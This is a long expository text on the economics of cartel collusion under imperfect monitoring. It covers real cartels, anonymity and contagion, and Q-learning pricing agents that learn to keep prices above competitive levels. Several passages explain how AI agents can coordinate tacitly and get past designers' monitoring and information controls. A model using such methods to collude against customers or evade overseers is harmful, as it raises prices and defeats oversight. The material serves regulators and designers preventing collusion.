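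Cartels can often avoid price wars by making the suspected cheat pay compensation or by giving it a smaller share of the market for a while. That doesn't work here, because a low price does not show who overproduced. If firm A has to pay firm B whenever the price is low, A has a reason to limit its output, but B gains from overproducing to push the price down. When Sannikov and Skrzypacz add the two firms' incentive constraints together, the payments cancel out. Only a punishment that reduces the firms' combined profit can deter both, and they would impose it too often when neither had cheated.

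The early history of the lysine cartel, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe, fits this account. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching whether the market kept to it. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but ADM suggested that others could be at fault. The cartel then had its trade association collect output figures from each company every month. Any company that sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures removed two of the three conditions, since information now arrived in batches and showed which company had overproduced.

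Sudden events change how quickly false alarms multiply. Firms may learn of cheating through rare, distinct incidents that are more common when somebody cheats, such as a customer mentioning a rival's discount. Halving the time between moves then halves the chance of a false alarm per move, and some collusion survives however fast the firms move. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) analysed incidents of this kind in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They also analysed rare incidents that are signs of good behaviour. Firms would then have to punish the absence of an incident, which is normal over a short interval, so symmetric cooperation becomes impossible.

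The impossibility result is about how often firms move. If the time between moves is fixed and the firms become more patient, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusion in their model approaches full monopoly profit. With bell-shaped noise, an extremely low price is far more likely after cheating than without it, so patient firms can limit price wars to those rare cases. The duopoly's two-valued signal never gives evidence that strong, so its firms stay at or below 8. This gives designers a reason to publish a coarse reading, such as "normal" or "low", rather than an exact figure with noise added.

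Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated quantity-setting game with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. The ability to react quickly helps players collude when they can see each other's choices, but in the experiment this advantage disappeared when the price was noisy. This result does not show that noise makes collusion impossible.

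Software agents that reprice every few seconds easily meet the condition on speed. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the market. An agent that competes for individual orders learns of a rival's discount suddenly, when it loses an order, and many online sellers can read each other's prices directly. A designer who wants to rely on this result has to control both of these conditions and keep the agents from getting a company-by-company breakdown at the end of the month.

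### Reports that arrive late

The lysine producers' monthly figures arrived later than spot prices but served the cartel better, partly because they named each company. A delay can also help colluders even when the information itself stays the same. Pearce and colleagues distinguish three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter time for which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. The three are equivalent under perfect monitoring but not under imperfect monitoring, where a longer lag can support more cooperation.

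The duopoly also illustrates this if p = 0.1 and q = 0.3 as before, but the firms are very patient, with δ = 0.99. If they see a signal after every round, their average profit is at most 8. If their signals and profits instead reach them two at a time, after every second round, they can start a price war only when both signals are bad, and then only about half the time. Both signals are bad 1% of the time without cheating, and 3% of the time if one firm undercuts in one of the rounds. Two bad signals are therefore still three times as likely after cheating, but a single threat now covers two rounds. This halves the loss from false alarms and raises the firms' average profit to 9.

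The delay is essential to this. If the firms saw a good first signal immediately, they would know that two bad signals could no longer occur, and each could undercut in the second round without risk. A firm that has to wait cannot tell whether undercutting is safe. If the firm has already undercut once, doing so again raises the chance of two bad signals from 3% to 9%.

The same delay has the opposite effect on less patient firms, with δ = 0.9. Punishing only after two bad signals happens too rarely to deter undercutting. Even if any bad signal in the pair starts a permanent price war, a firm that undercuts in both rounds gains 7.6 and expects to lose only about 7.2. So reporting every second round raises profits at δ = 0.99 but ends the high price at δ = 0.9, which reports after every round would have sustained. A designer who delays information without knowing how patient the agents are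 could get either result.

### Cartels that hid their own figures

Kandori's result covers public signals. When each agent has private information, nobody can make it act on a blurred version of what it knows, and more information can then weaken coordination. Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of giving a cartel's members more information:

- Monitoring: members can detect cheating more easily.
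- Coordination: the cartel can fit its prices to market conditions more closely.
- Deviation: a member that wants to cheat can choose a better time and place to do it.

The first two usually help the cartel and the third hurts it. The paper illustrates the third with two sellers who each take a cart of ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Ice cream sells on sunny days and umbrellas on rainy ones, and if both sellers bring the same thing, they have to cut the price. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever is in demand and share a smaller profit.

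Their main theorem concerns cartels that divide the market. Each firm can serve its home market more cheaply than its rivals can, and the firms agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Demand in each market changes over time but tends to persist. A firm doesn't need a rival's sales figures to set its own price at home, or to detect cheating, since it notices at once if the rival enters its home market. The figures are useful only for finding out where demand is strong before invading. In this setting, the more precisely the firms observe each other, the more patient they have to be for the agreement to hold.

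One of their examples has ten firms. In every period half the markets have high demand and half have low, so the industry total doesn't reveal which are which. In the values they use for a graph, buyers would take 4 units at a price of zero in a high-demand market and 3 in a low-demand one, and serving a foreign market costs 1 per unit. If a market also stays in the same state 90% of the time, their formulas give a one-period gain from invading every other market of 10.4 for a firm that sees only the total, and 12.7 for one that sees every rival's prices and sales. The discount factor needed to deter the invasion is about 0.79 in the first case and about 0.82 in the second. Secrecy would therefore save the agreement only if the firms' discount factor, which measures their patience, lies in that narrow range.

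Three European cartels behaved as if they benefited from hiding members' individual sales from one another. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel in Italy passed a calculator around the table, and each secretly added its own sales. Everyone saw only the total, so each firm could work out its own market share but nobody else's. In the plasterboard cartel, four firms gave their figures in confidence to an independent consultant, who returned the sum. The copper plumbing tubes cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, at first circulated a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries by country. Later, as its members cooperated more closely, they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only aggregates. Each cartel relied at least to some extent on protecting home markets or allocating customers. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that the cartels hid the figures to comply with the law, since they were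 plainly illegal anyway.

A simpler explanation is that firms report more honestly when their rivals will not see the figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky agree this is plausible but point out that some cartels audited their members' books and so did not depend on honesty. Their statistical evidence is thin. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on pooled figures also protected home markets, compared with ten of twenty others, a difference that is not statistically significant. The lysine cartel fits the theory badly because it also protected home markets but collected figures company by company. The cases show that cartels can work with pooled data and that some preferred it, but not that the pooling held them together.

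Secrecy about past actions can matter even if demand never changes. In another of their examples, firm 2 could profitably enter firm 1's market whenever firm 1 prices high. Firm 1 is so impatient that it will price low to keep firm 2 out only if it can price high in the next period. If firm 2 sees the low price, it knows a high one comes next and enters. A go-between can solve this by telling firm 1 to alternate between high and low prices without telling firm 2 which periods are which. Firm 2 then never thinks a high price is more than 50% likely, so it stays out. The full version of this example works for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. A more elaborate scheme could widen that range, but as it stands the example shows little more than that the effect is possible.

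### A secret winning bid

The deviation effect is stronger in bidding rings. In a ring that takes turns to win contracts, the designated losers know roughly what the winner will bid, and any of them can take the contract by bidding slightly less. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) shows that the winner can counter this by randomising its bid and keeping it secret.

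Suppose two firms with no costs take turns winning contracts, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a designated loser who cheats would forfeit future profits worth 100. If the loser knows the winning bid, that bid can't exceed 100, because the loser would then gain by undercutting it. Suppose instead that the winner draws its bid at random between 100 and 190, so that the chance of bidding at least b is 100/b. If the loser cheats by bidding just under 125, it wins 80% of the time and earns 100 on average. If it bids 160, it wins 62.5% of the time and again earns 100 on average. No bid earns the loser more than it would forfeit, so it has no reason to cheat, and the winning bid averages about 164.

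The range stops at 190 because the winner also needs a reason to use the bid it draws. Its future in the ring is worth 90, so if it drew a bid more than 90 below the losers' bids, it would do better to ignore the draw and bid just under them. (This assumes the buyer is willing to pay at least 190.) Randomising is worthwhile only for large contracts. When a contract is small compared with the future profits at stake, nobody is tempted to steal it, and the winner can bid the buyer's maximum.

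Kawai and colleagues test this against the court records of a ring of building contractors in Kumatori, a town in Japan. The ring's usual contracts had a maximum price of about 37.5 million yen, and the winner typically bid less than 1% below the next bidder. In August 2006, five members bid on a contract about 17.5 times as large, to rebuild a public housing complex. The designated winner had the project plans collected straight after the town's briefing, and the other four firms got them back only the day before the auction, too late to estimate their costs properly. On the day of the auction, an organiser showed each of the four a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen. The winner bid 630 million, and the others bid between 705 and 723 million. According to the court, the organisers set the losing bids that high so that the losers could not guess the winning bid.

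This evidence is unusually direct because the record includes the motive, but it comes from a single auction. The court documents show that the ring kept the bid secret, but not that anyone drew it at random. The ring also depended on organisers who talked to every bidder, so its collusion was explicit. Agents that coordinate tacitly have no such organiser, although their platform might happen to hide from them the same information that a ring would want hidden.

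### An intermediary that decides what to reveal

Firms that share pricing software already have somebody in that position. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model an intermediary that can observe demand, which its clients cannot, and tells them whatever maximises their joint profit. The clients sell an identical product and see all of each other's past prices.

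The firms are most tempted to undercut when demand is strong, because the immediate gain is then large compared with the future profits they would lose. If they all know that demand is strong, they have to lower the price to make undercutting less attractive, so a fully informed cartel has its lowest margins in a boom. The intermediary does better by revealing the exact level of demand only when it is below some cutoff, and the firms then charge the monopoly price. Above the cutoff, it reveals only that demand is high. Because no firm then knows when undercutting would gain the most, the firms can charge the monopoly price for the average of the high levels.

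A numerical example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let two firms have a discount factor of 0.55 and no costs, and let buyers take s − p units at a price of p, where s is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4. A monopolist who knew s would charge s/2. The cutoff in this case is about 2.72, and the firms charge these prices:

| Demand level s | Price if the firms know s | Price if the intermediary hides high demand |
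|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| 4.0 | 0.76 | 1.68 |

The firms' joint profit rises from 2.02 to 2.31 per round, almost as much as the 2.33 of a fully informed monopolist. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that selective disclosure does not lower the price at any level of demand, compared with full disclosure. At some levels it pushes the price above what a monopolist would charge, as in the second row. They also show that, with demand of this kind, the best policy for consumers is to reveal only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, rather than publish everything. The cutoff is chosen so that firms start a price war when they learn that demand is high.

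The model makes the simplifying assumptions that every firm uses the intermediary and that the intermediary cares only about its clients' joint profit. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite work by Harrington and Ortner in which demand shocks hit individual firms and cancel out across the market, and full disclosure is best for the firms. They connect their own model to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords without showing them the underlying data, but they have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds the data to stop landlords from undercutting.

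### Which way the effect goes

The effect of hiding information depends largely on whether it concerns past conduct or present opportunities. In the intermediary model, clients see every past price, which they need in order to punish cheating, and lack only the current level of demand, which would help them cheat. Hiding past prices and publishing current demand would weaken collusion in that market for both reasons. But past conduct often reveals present opportunities. In the market-division model, information about a rival's sales last month endangers the cartel because it shows where demand is strong this month.

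Hiding past actions is most likely to work when agents have no other way to notice cheating. In a single market where a discount could easily go unseen, the monitoring effect should dominate. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a companion result of theirs, in which full transparency is best for firms that compete on quantity, or on price with differentiated products, as long as demand is linear. But if agents have divided up customers or territories, each will notice an intrusion without published data, and hiding the data mainly protects them from one another.

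Partly blurring what firms see can make collusion easier than full transparency or none. Sugaya and Wolitzky show this with two firms that agree to stay out of each other's home markets. The level of transparency determines both how well a firm knows demand in the other's market and how likely the other is to notice an attempted entry that wins no sales. At full transparency, a firm that cheats knows exactly when demand abroad is high and never enters in vain. At zero transparency it has to guess, but nobody notices a failed attempt. The firms must be equally patient in both cases for the agreement to hold. At any level in between, a cheating firm risks being caught without having won any sales, so the agreement can hold with less patient firms. A regulator who replaced full publication with somewhat noisy publication would therefore make this market easier to divide. The more persistent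 demand is, the more blur helps the cartel, because old information stays useful to a cheating firm for longer.

Hiding information also matters less when agents are patient. In the example with the intermediary, two firms with a discount factor above about 0.63 can charge the monopoly price at every level of demand even if they know what demand is, so hiding demand from them does not help them collude. With ten firms, the threshold is about 0.94. Agents that reprice daily would usually be more patient than that, so they would not need anyone to hide demand from them, and most ways of blurring past conduct would not stop them either. Blurring can still stop them when a bad signal is hardly more likely after cheating than without it, or when agents move very fast and see only a noisy total.

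## Hiding who the counterpart is and changing partners

A price war deters undercutting in the duopoly because the two firms meet again in the next round. A designer can prevent this by changing the agents' partners. Suppose a platform pairs N sellers at random in every round, perhaps to compete for a single customer, and each pair plays the duopoly game. Theorists call this random matching.

If the sellers can recognise each other, changing partners only slows retaliation, because a seller can still price low whenever it meets someone who once undercut it. Two given sellers meet in each round with probability p = 1/(N−1), so the earlier threshold of 4/(4 + 5p) applies. The threat of retaliation sustains the high price in groups of up to 24 sellers at a discount factor of 0.95, and up to 124 at 0.99.

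Hiding identities as well removes this threat, because a seller cannot tell whether its current partner is the one that undercut it, but the seller can still punish everybody.

### Contagion

Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can sustain cooperation by punishing everyone after a defection. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) describes the rule, under which each player cooperates until any partner defects and then defects against everyone. If seller A undercuts seller B, B prices low against its next partner, which then does the same to its own next partner. The number of sellers pricing low roughly doubles each round, until A also faces low prices from every partner it meets.

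With four sellers, A has a 1/3 chance of meeting B again in the round after undercutting B, in which case both earn 5. Otherwise, A undercuts a new partner and earns 14, B undercuts the fourth seller, and everyone prices low from then on. *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) gives the general condition for sustaining cooperation in groups of four. With the duopoly's profits, that condition is 9δ² + 13δ ≥ 12, or δ ≥ 0.64.

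The same calculation for other group sizes gives these approximate thresholds:

| Sellers | Smallest δ if each seller punishes only those who undercut it | Smallest δ with contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

In every group larger than two, contagion requires less patience from agents than personal retaliation does, because it doesn't depend on the same pair meeting again. Even among a thousand sellers, it reaches most of them in about ten rounds. So, in theory, hiding identities removes the threat of personal retaliation but leaves the stronger threat of contagion.

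The threat also has to be credible. A seller that has just met a low price must be willing to pass it on, even though pricing high would slow the collapse. In the group of four, sparing an innocent partner costs 4 now and is worth at most 3 later, so the seller passes the low price on. But if undercutting earned 12 instead of 14, sparing a partner in a large group of very patient sellers would cost 2 and be worth nearly 3, and the threat would not be credible. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that cooperating with a defector causes a large loss, and Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

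In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random draw decides whether all the players forgive past defections and start again. The chance of an amnesty is set so that a player is only just deterred from defecting first. Once defection is spreading, one more defector does less additional harm, so a player who has met a defector prefers to defect. With 100 sellers, a discount factor of 0.99 and the smaller gain from undercutting, an amnesty in about 18% of rounds would be enough. Sufficiently patient players don't need the random draw if they all know the round number. They can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another. Each game's future then matters less because its rounds are further apart.

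An amnesty has the same effect as wiping every seller's memory at once, provided the sellers start again with a high price. Occasional wipes of the whole group could therefore make contagion more credible, but frequent wipes would stop it. In the original duopoly with 100 sellers and a discount factor of 0.99, contagion fails if wipes follow more than about 12% of rounds.

Mistakes are a bigger obstacle. If each of 100 sellers accidentally sets a low price in 1% of rounds, at least one does so in 63% of rounds, and without amnesties the high price collapses almost immediately. Cooperation in Ellison's version survives small, independent errors but not agents that always defect. These agents restart the contagion after every amnesty, and a player who believes there are many of them has no reason to cooperate again.

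Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups when an uncertain number of players never cooperate, given a technical assumption about that uncertainty. Making identities visible helps little when (1−δ)√N is large, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of players. With a discount factor of 0.99, this expression reaches 1 at 10,000 players. Wolitzky (2022) surveys this work in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and argues that realistic communities need personalised sanctions and extensive information, and cannot rely on collective punishment alone.

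This suggests that a designer could easily supplement anonymity by adding a few agents programmed always to price competitively, without letting the others know how many there are. However, the theorem concerns very large groups, and Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that players can escape it by splitting into smaller groups, though they lose some trade by doing so.

### What a record of past play restores

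Platforms seldom hide everything about a new partner, since users want to know whom they can trust. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that punishment by third parties can sustain cooperation in a large community when players see only their current partner's past actions.

His construction is easiest to follow if a seller in the duopoly that prices high against a low price earns 1 instead of 2. A seller then gains 4 by pricing low, whatever its partner does, and at either price it earns 9 more when its partner prices high. Each seller prices high with a partner that priced high last time and is less likely to do so with one that priced low. If that probability is lower by 4/(9δ), where δ is the discount factor (about 49 percentage points when δ is 0.9), the gain from pricing low equals the discounted expected loss in the next round. Every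 seller is then indifferent between the two prices, so it is willing to follow the rule.

The weakness is that an indifferent seller has no reason to consult the record. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything, although letting the players talk can restore it.

Whether sellers have a strict reason to follow the rule depends on what the record contains. If the record in the original duopoly lists only a seller's own past prices, each low price costs the seller the same future profit, L, whoever its partner was. To price high with a well-behaved partner, the seller needs L to be above 4. To price low with an offender, which gains it only 3, it needs L to be below 3, so no value of L gives it a reason to do both. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation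 in Large Societies* that when defecting gains at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector, no record of this kind supports any cooperation in strict equilibrium.

But if a seller charging the high price against a low-priced rival earned 0 instead of 2, L would only need to lie between 4 and 5, and such records could sustain the high price. In a market with two possible prices, Clark and colleagues find that the incentives resemble this second example whenever the low price is more than half the high one. Competition on quantity usually resembles the first. A designer therefore needs to know the payoffs to tell whether publishing agents' own past actions is safe.

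Recording what both sides did in each match removes the difficulty. A seller keeps its good standing as long as both prices in each of its matches were high or both were low. It loses that standing if it undercuts a partner that priced high, but not if it and an offender both price low. Clark and colleagues prove that such records can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, given long-lived players and few recording errors. They note that eBay's ratings lack this context, while Airbnb provides some of it by letting users look up the feedback a partner left for others.

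Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, ask what happens when players see only a small random sample of a partner's past, and a few players are committed to fixed behaviour. They find that such players undermine both contagion and Takahashi's construction. Their results for samples of at least two past matches, in the duopoly's terms, are as follows:

| What a seller sees of its partner's past matches | When the high price can last |
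|---|---|
| The partner's own prices | If undercutting gains less against a high price than against a low one |
| Only whether both sides priced high | If undercutting gains less than half of what it costs the other side |
| Both sides' prices | The same condition |
| The partner's prices, but only against sellers that priced high | Always |

The duopoly fails the first condition and lies exactly on the boundary of the second, since undercutting gains a seller 4 and costs the other seller 8. Deleting part of a record can help colluders. The last format contains less information than the one above it but supports cooperation in more cases, because a seller can punish an offender without the punishment appearing on its own record.

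A simple label may be enough to sustain cooperation. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it by a systematic rule. Letting agents refuse a partner also makes punishment easier. Clark and colleagues find that a record of a player's own actions can then support cooperation without showing why the player refused, because refusing to deal with a cooperative partner brings no gain.

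### An experiment with strangers

Camera and Casari tested how much anonymity matters to people. They recruited 160 students at Purdue University and put them in groups of four. In each round a computer paired the members of a group at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 10 each, while a lone defector earned 30 and its partner 5. After every round the game continued with probability 0.95. Each student played five such games, never meeting the same person in more than one, which gave 50 groups for each of four treatments:

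| Treatment | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Students saw only what their own partners did, without names | 59.5% |
| Students saw everyone's actions, without names | 58.6% |
| As in the first treatment, but students could pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner | 74.2% |
| Students saw everyone's actions, with an identity number for each player | 81.5% |

Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all four treatments, so the differences between them come from how people chose to use the information. In the first treatment, contagion required a discount factor of only 0.44, where the discount factor is the continuation probability. Seeing everyone's actions made no difference to cooperation when identities were hidden, but cooperation was more than 20 percentage points higher when identities were also visible.

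Students in groups this small still cooperated when they were anonymous, and they cooperated more with practice. In the first treatment, cooperation rose from 55.2% in the first two games to 66.5% in the last two. Group size seems to have mattered more. When Camera and Casari ran this treatment with groups of 14, cooperation fell to 23.6%, although these students played only one game and so had less practice.

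After a partner defected, the students became persistently less cooperative, but about 40% of actions in the first treatment didn't fit the strict contagion rule. When they could identify partners, they mostly punished those who had cheated them personally and paid little attention to how partners had treated others. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, likewise report that showing people their partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself, partly because some players always defect. Software agents that make fuller use of these records could respond more strongly.

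Cooperators used the option to spend points on punishment in 58% of their encounters with defectors. Selfish players should have been unaffected by this option, since using it would only lower their own score. Punishment let an anonymous victim retaliate before the pair separated, so the defector could not avoid it by changing partners afterwards.

### What a designer has to control

The contagion threshold depends on how many agents can actually meet. A platform with a thousand sellers may have only four that sell a particular product in a particular town, and for those four the threshold is 0.64, not 0.92. Agents that can choose their partners may also form small groups of their own.

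Partners have to change very often to prevent direct punishment from working. Suppose each pair of sellers separates after any round with probability r, and every new pair starts afresh. Direct punishment still works if δ(1−r) is at least 4/9, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.95, the designer would have to separate pairs after more than 53% of rounds. By the same reasoning, an operator that only occasionally replaces a language-model agent's partner would not prevent direct punishment from working.

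Labels also have to change, because a permanent pseudonym allows the same retaliation as a real name. Agents are harder to punish if they can discard a bad name and return under a new one, but Wolitzky describes a way around this from work by Friedman and Resnick. Newcomers cooperate even though established agents sometimes defect against them, so an agent that starts again under a new name is worse off. Mistakes limit how much cooperation these "dues" can sustain, but don't eliminate it.

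Agents may also recognise each other without labels, by writing style, response time or habitual prices. Even unreliable recognition can support coordination. In a group of ten sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, personal retaliation sustains the high price if two sellers that meet again recognise each other about 38% of the time, ignoring mistaken identity. A designer can standardise message formats, release all actions at the same moment and round prices so that the last digits don't identify the seller. The overseer can still keep a log of who met whom and use it to test whether agents treat former partners differently from strangers.

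## Reinforcement learning agents with short memory or a blurred view

The theory so far concerns players who already know the game and choose the best strategy. Pricing software may instead learn by trial and error, and economists have simulated such learners to see whether they find collusive strategies on their own. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple method in which the designer decides what an agent can remember and see.

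### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can distinguish, called a state, and a column for every action. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the state in the duopoly example is the pair of prices from the last round, the table has four rows and two columns.

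After each round the agent updates one entry, for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest entry in the next state's row]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one new experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the rival follows win-stay, lose-shift. Both firms priced high last round, and the agent undercuts and earns 14. It has already learned that the best it can expect from the next state is 195 (one round of price war at 5, then 10 in every later round). If the agent's entry for undercutting was 180, the entry rises to 0.85 × 180 + 0.15 × (14 + 0.95 × 195), or about 182.9. With repetition this entry approaches 199.25, while the entry for pricing high approaches 200. The agent therefore learns to price high, although it has no model of its rival and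 no concept of punishment. Because the two values differ by less than half a percent, the agent may need many attempts to rank them correctly.

The agent also has to try actions that look poor. In the usual scheme, it picks an action at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry. The probability ε starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero.

An agent's state definition determines what it can remember and observe. An agent whose state is the last k rounds of prices has bounded recall of k rounds, and one whose state is a market-wide price cannot observe individual actions. Longer memory makes the table this kind of agent learns much larger. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table needs 225 rows for one round of memory and 50,625 for two, and the agent still updates only one entry at a time.

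### High prices with one round of memory

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) established the method that many later studies follow. Two agents sell similar products and simultaneously choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The discount factor is 0.95, and the state is the two prices from the previous round. The same two agents play until neither has changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 such sessions for each setting.

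They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under full collusion. It was 85% at the settings the researchers examined most closely, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded.

To find out why neither agent undercut, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut was. In most cases the agents returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the agent that had cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted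 profit on average. The agents never learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing a price cut indefinitely, because their experimentation would keep setting it off and cooperation would almost never recover.

With no memory, the agents could not link a price cut to the price war that followed, and the profit gain was only slightly above what the spacing of the available prices would produce by itself. Most of the profit gain in this experiment therefore came from adding the first round of memory, although other learners have reached high prices without any. Calvano and colleagues suggest that one round has such a large effect because the 225 possible price pairs can carry information that a longer memory would otherwise have to hold.

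A second round of memory could even hinder these agents, because it would enlarge the table from 3,375 entries to 759,375, the same size as for four firms with one round of memory. The profit gain fell from 64% with three firms to 56% with four, partly because the table was larger. When the researchers gave three agents more time to explore, their profit gain rose to about 75%.

### Whether the price war is a punishment

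A limit on memory can lower prices only if the agents use their memory to keep prices high. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, reproduced the price war but doubt that it is a punishment. When they forced one agent to *raise* its price for a round, the other still cut its price, although it could have gained customers by leaving it unchanged. They suggest that the agents may simply have learned to return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

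In the original experiment, both agents responded to a small forced price cut by cutting their prices further before returning to the old level. A system that only drifted back to its resting point would not be expected to cut further first. Even a crude response can deter undercutting. The agents' response to the forced price rise shows that they react badly to unfamiliar states, but it does not change the finding that a price cut loses money.

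High prices can also persist without deterrence. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies Q-learners with one round of memory whose Q-tables start at zero. If the agents all choose the same high price throughout exploration, they never discover that undercutting is profitable, so they keep that price permanently. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The proof derives a minimum probability for this outcome from one such sequence of choices, so it shows that the outcome can happen, but not how often. Shortening these agents' memory would not lower their prices, because they do not use it.

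Calvano and colleagues checked for such failures to learn. In about half of their sessions, neither agent could have gained by changing only its own strategy. In the rest, the agents were usually close to their best replies. These failures therefore explain little of the 85%.

### Seeing only the market price

The same four economists, Calzolari and colleagues, then blurred the agents' view. Two Q-learners each chose how much to produce, from 15 levels between 70 and 105 units. The market price was a demand level minus total output. The demand level averaged 300, so each firm would produce 100 units under competition and 75 under full collusion. In the blurred version, the demand level was 290 or 310 with equal probability, and each agent's state was only the last round's market price.

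The researchers also ran the two changes separately, and later repeated the test with five demand levels from 250 to 350. The profit gains were:

| What agents see | Demand fixed at 300 | Demand 290 or 310 | Demand 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% | 84.42% |
| Last market price only | 89.60% | 76.25% | 71.93% |

Random demand lowered the profit gain by 4.44 points for agents that saw each other's outputs and by 13.35 points for agents that saw only the price. The researchers attribute the 8.91-point difference to imperfect monitoring. With the larger shocks, the same calculation gives almost 18 points. This figure is rougher because the runs with larger shocks also allowed more output levels, while the fixed-demand figures match those from runs with fewer levels.

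Customers benefit less than one might expect from these numbers. If both firms kept their output steady, a profit gain of 84.42% would correspond to a price of about 130, and one of 71.93% to about 124, compared with a competitive price of 100. So even when demand varied by up to a sixth in either direction and agents could not see each other's output, customers paid nearly a quarter more than under competition.

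Whether the noise persists between rounds also matters. When demand shocks tended to persist, agents that saw only the price reached a profit gain of about 86%. A designer who adds noise should therefore probably draw new noise each round.

### Price wars that fade

Agents with one round of memory cannot count the rounds of a price war. Suppose the price is always 300 minus the total output of two firms. Each firm normally produces 85 units, which gives a price of 130, but produces 100 if the last price was below 125. After one low price, both produce 100. The price is then 100, which is also below 125, so the war never ends.

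The learned strategies avoid this trap by making the response proportional to the fall in price. In a simplified version, each firm produces 85 if the last price was at least 130, and adds 4 units for every 10 the price fell short. If one firm overproduces by 15, the price falls to 115. In the next round both firms produce 91 and the price is 118. It then rises to 120.4, then 122.3, and so on back to 130. The firm that overproduced gains 450 in the first round and loses about 1,120 afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.95.

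The agents can tell from the price itself how far the price war has progressed, much as they could from the extra cents in the construction by Barlo and colleagues. These agents found a simpler form of that construction by trial and error, although it had looked too elaborate for two agents to find by chance. Weak demand sets off these price wars, as in Green and Porter's model. When shocks were large, the agents learned to ignore most variation among higher prices and to respond only when the price fell a long way.

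### Why less detail can help

With fixed demand, agents that saw only the market price colluded more than agents that saw each firm's output. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that this is either because a smaller table, with 555 entries instead of 3,375, lets agents try each entry more often before exploration ends, or because simpler strategies are easier to coordinate. Their simulations do not separate the two explanations. In a steady market, showing agents a total instead of individual figures could therefore make collusion worse.

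Simpler strategies may also survive a change of partner. Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had finished learning with new rivals, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. But the agents kept updating their tables and settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, with a profit gain somewhat lower than before. A designer who relies on changing partners would have to change them faster than the agents relearn.

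In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) ran a stricter test in which agents stopped learning before they faced unfamiliar rivals. In training, the profit gain was between 70% and 87%, depending on the firms' costs. When the new rival had the same costs as the training partner, profits fell to the competitive level on average and did not recover. When its costs differed, the profit gain fell by an average of 72%.

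The researchers attribute this to overfitting. With 20 possible prices, a strategy specifies a reply to each of 400 price pairs, but two agents visit only a few of these once their behavior settles. Two pairs of agents can reach the same high price but learn quite different replies to the other price pairs. When agents from different pairs meet, each misinterprets the other's moves.

The researchers then let each agent see only its own last price, which reduced its strategy to 20 replies. In markets with higher costs, the agents still learned to earn high profits, and their profits were now almost the same against agents they had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that restricting what agents observe can make collusion robust, and they warn regulators to look for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

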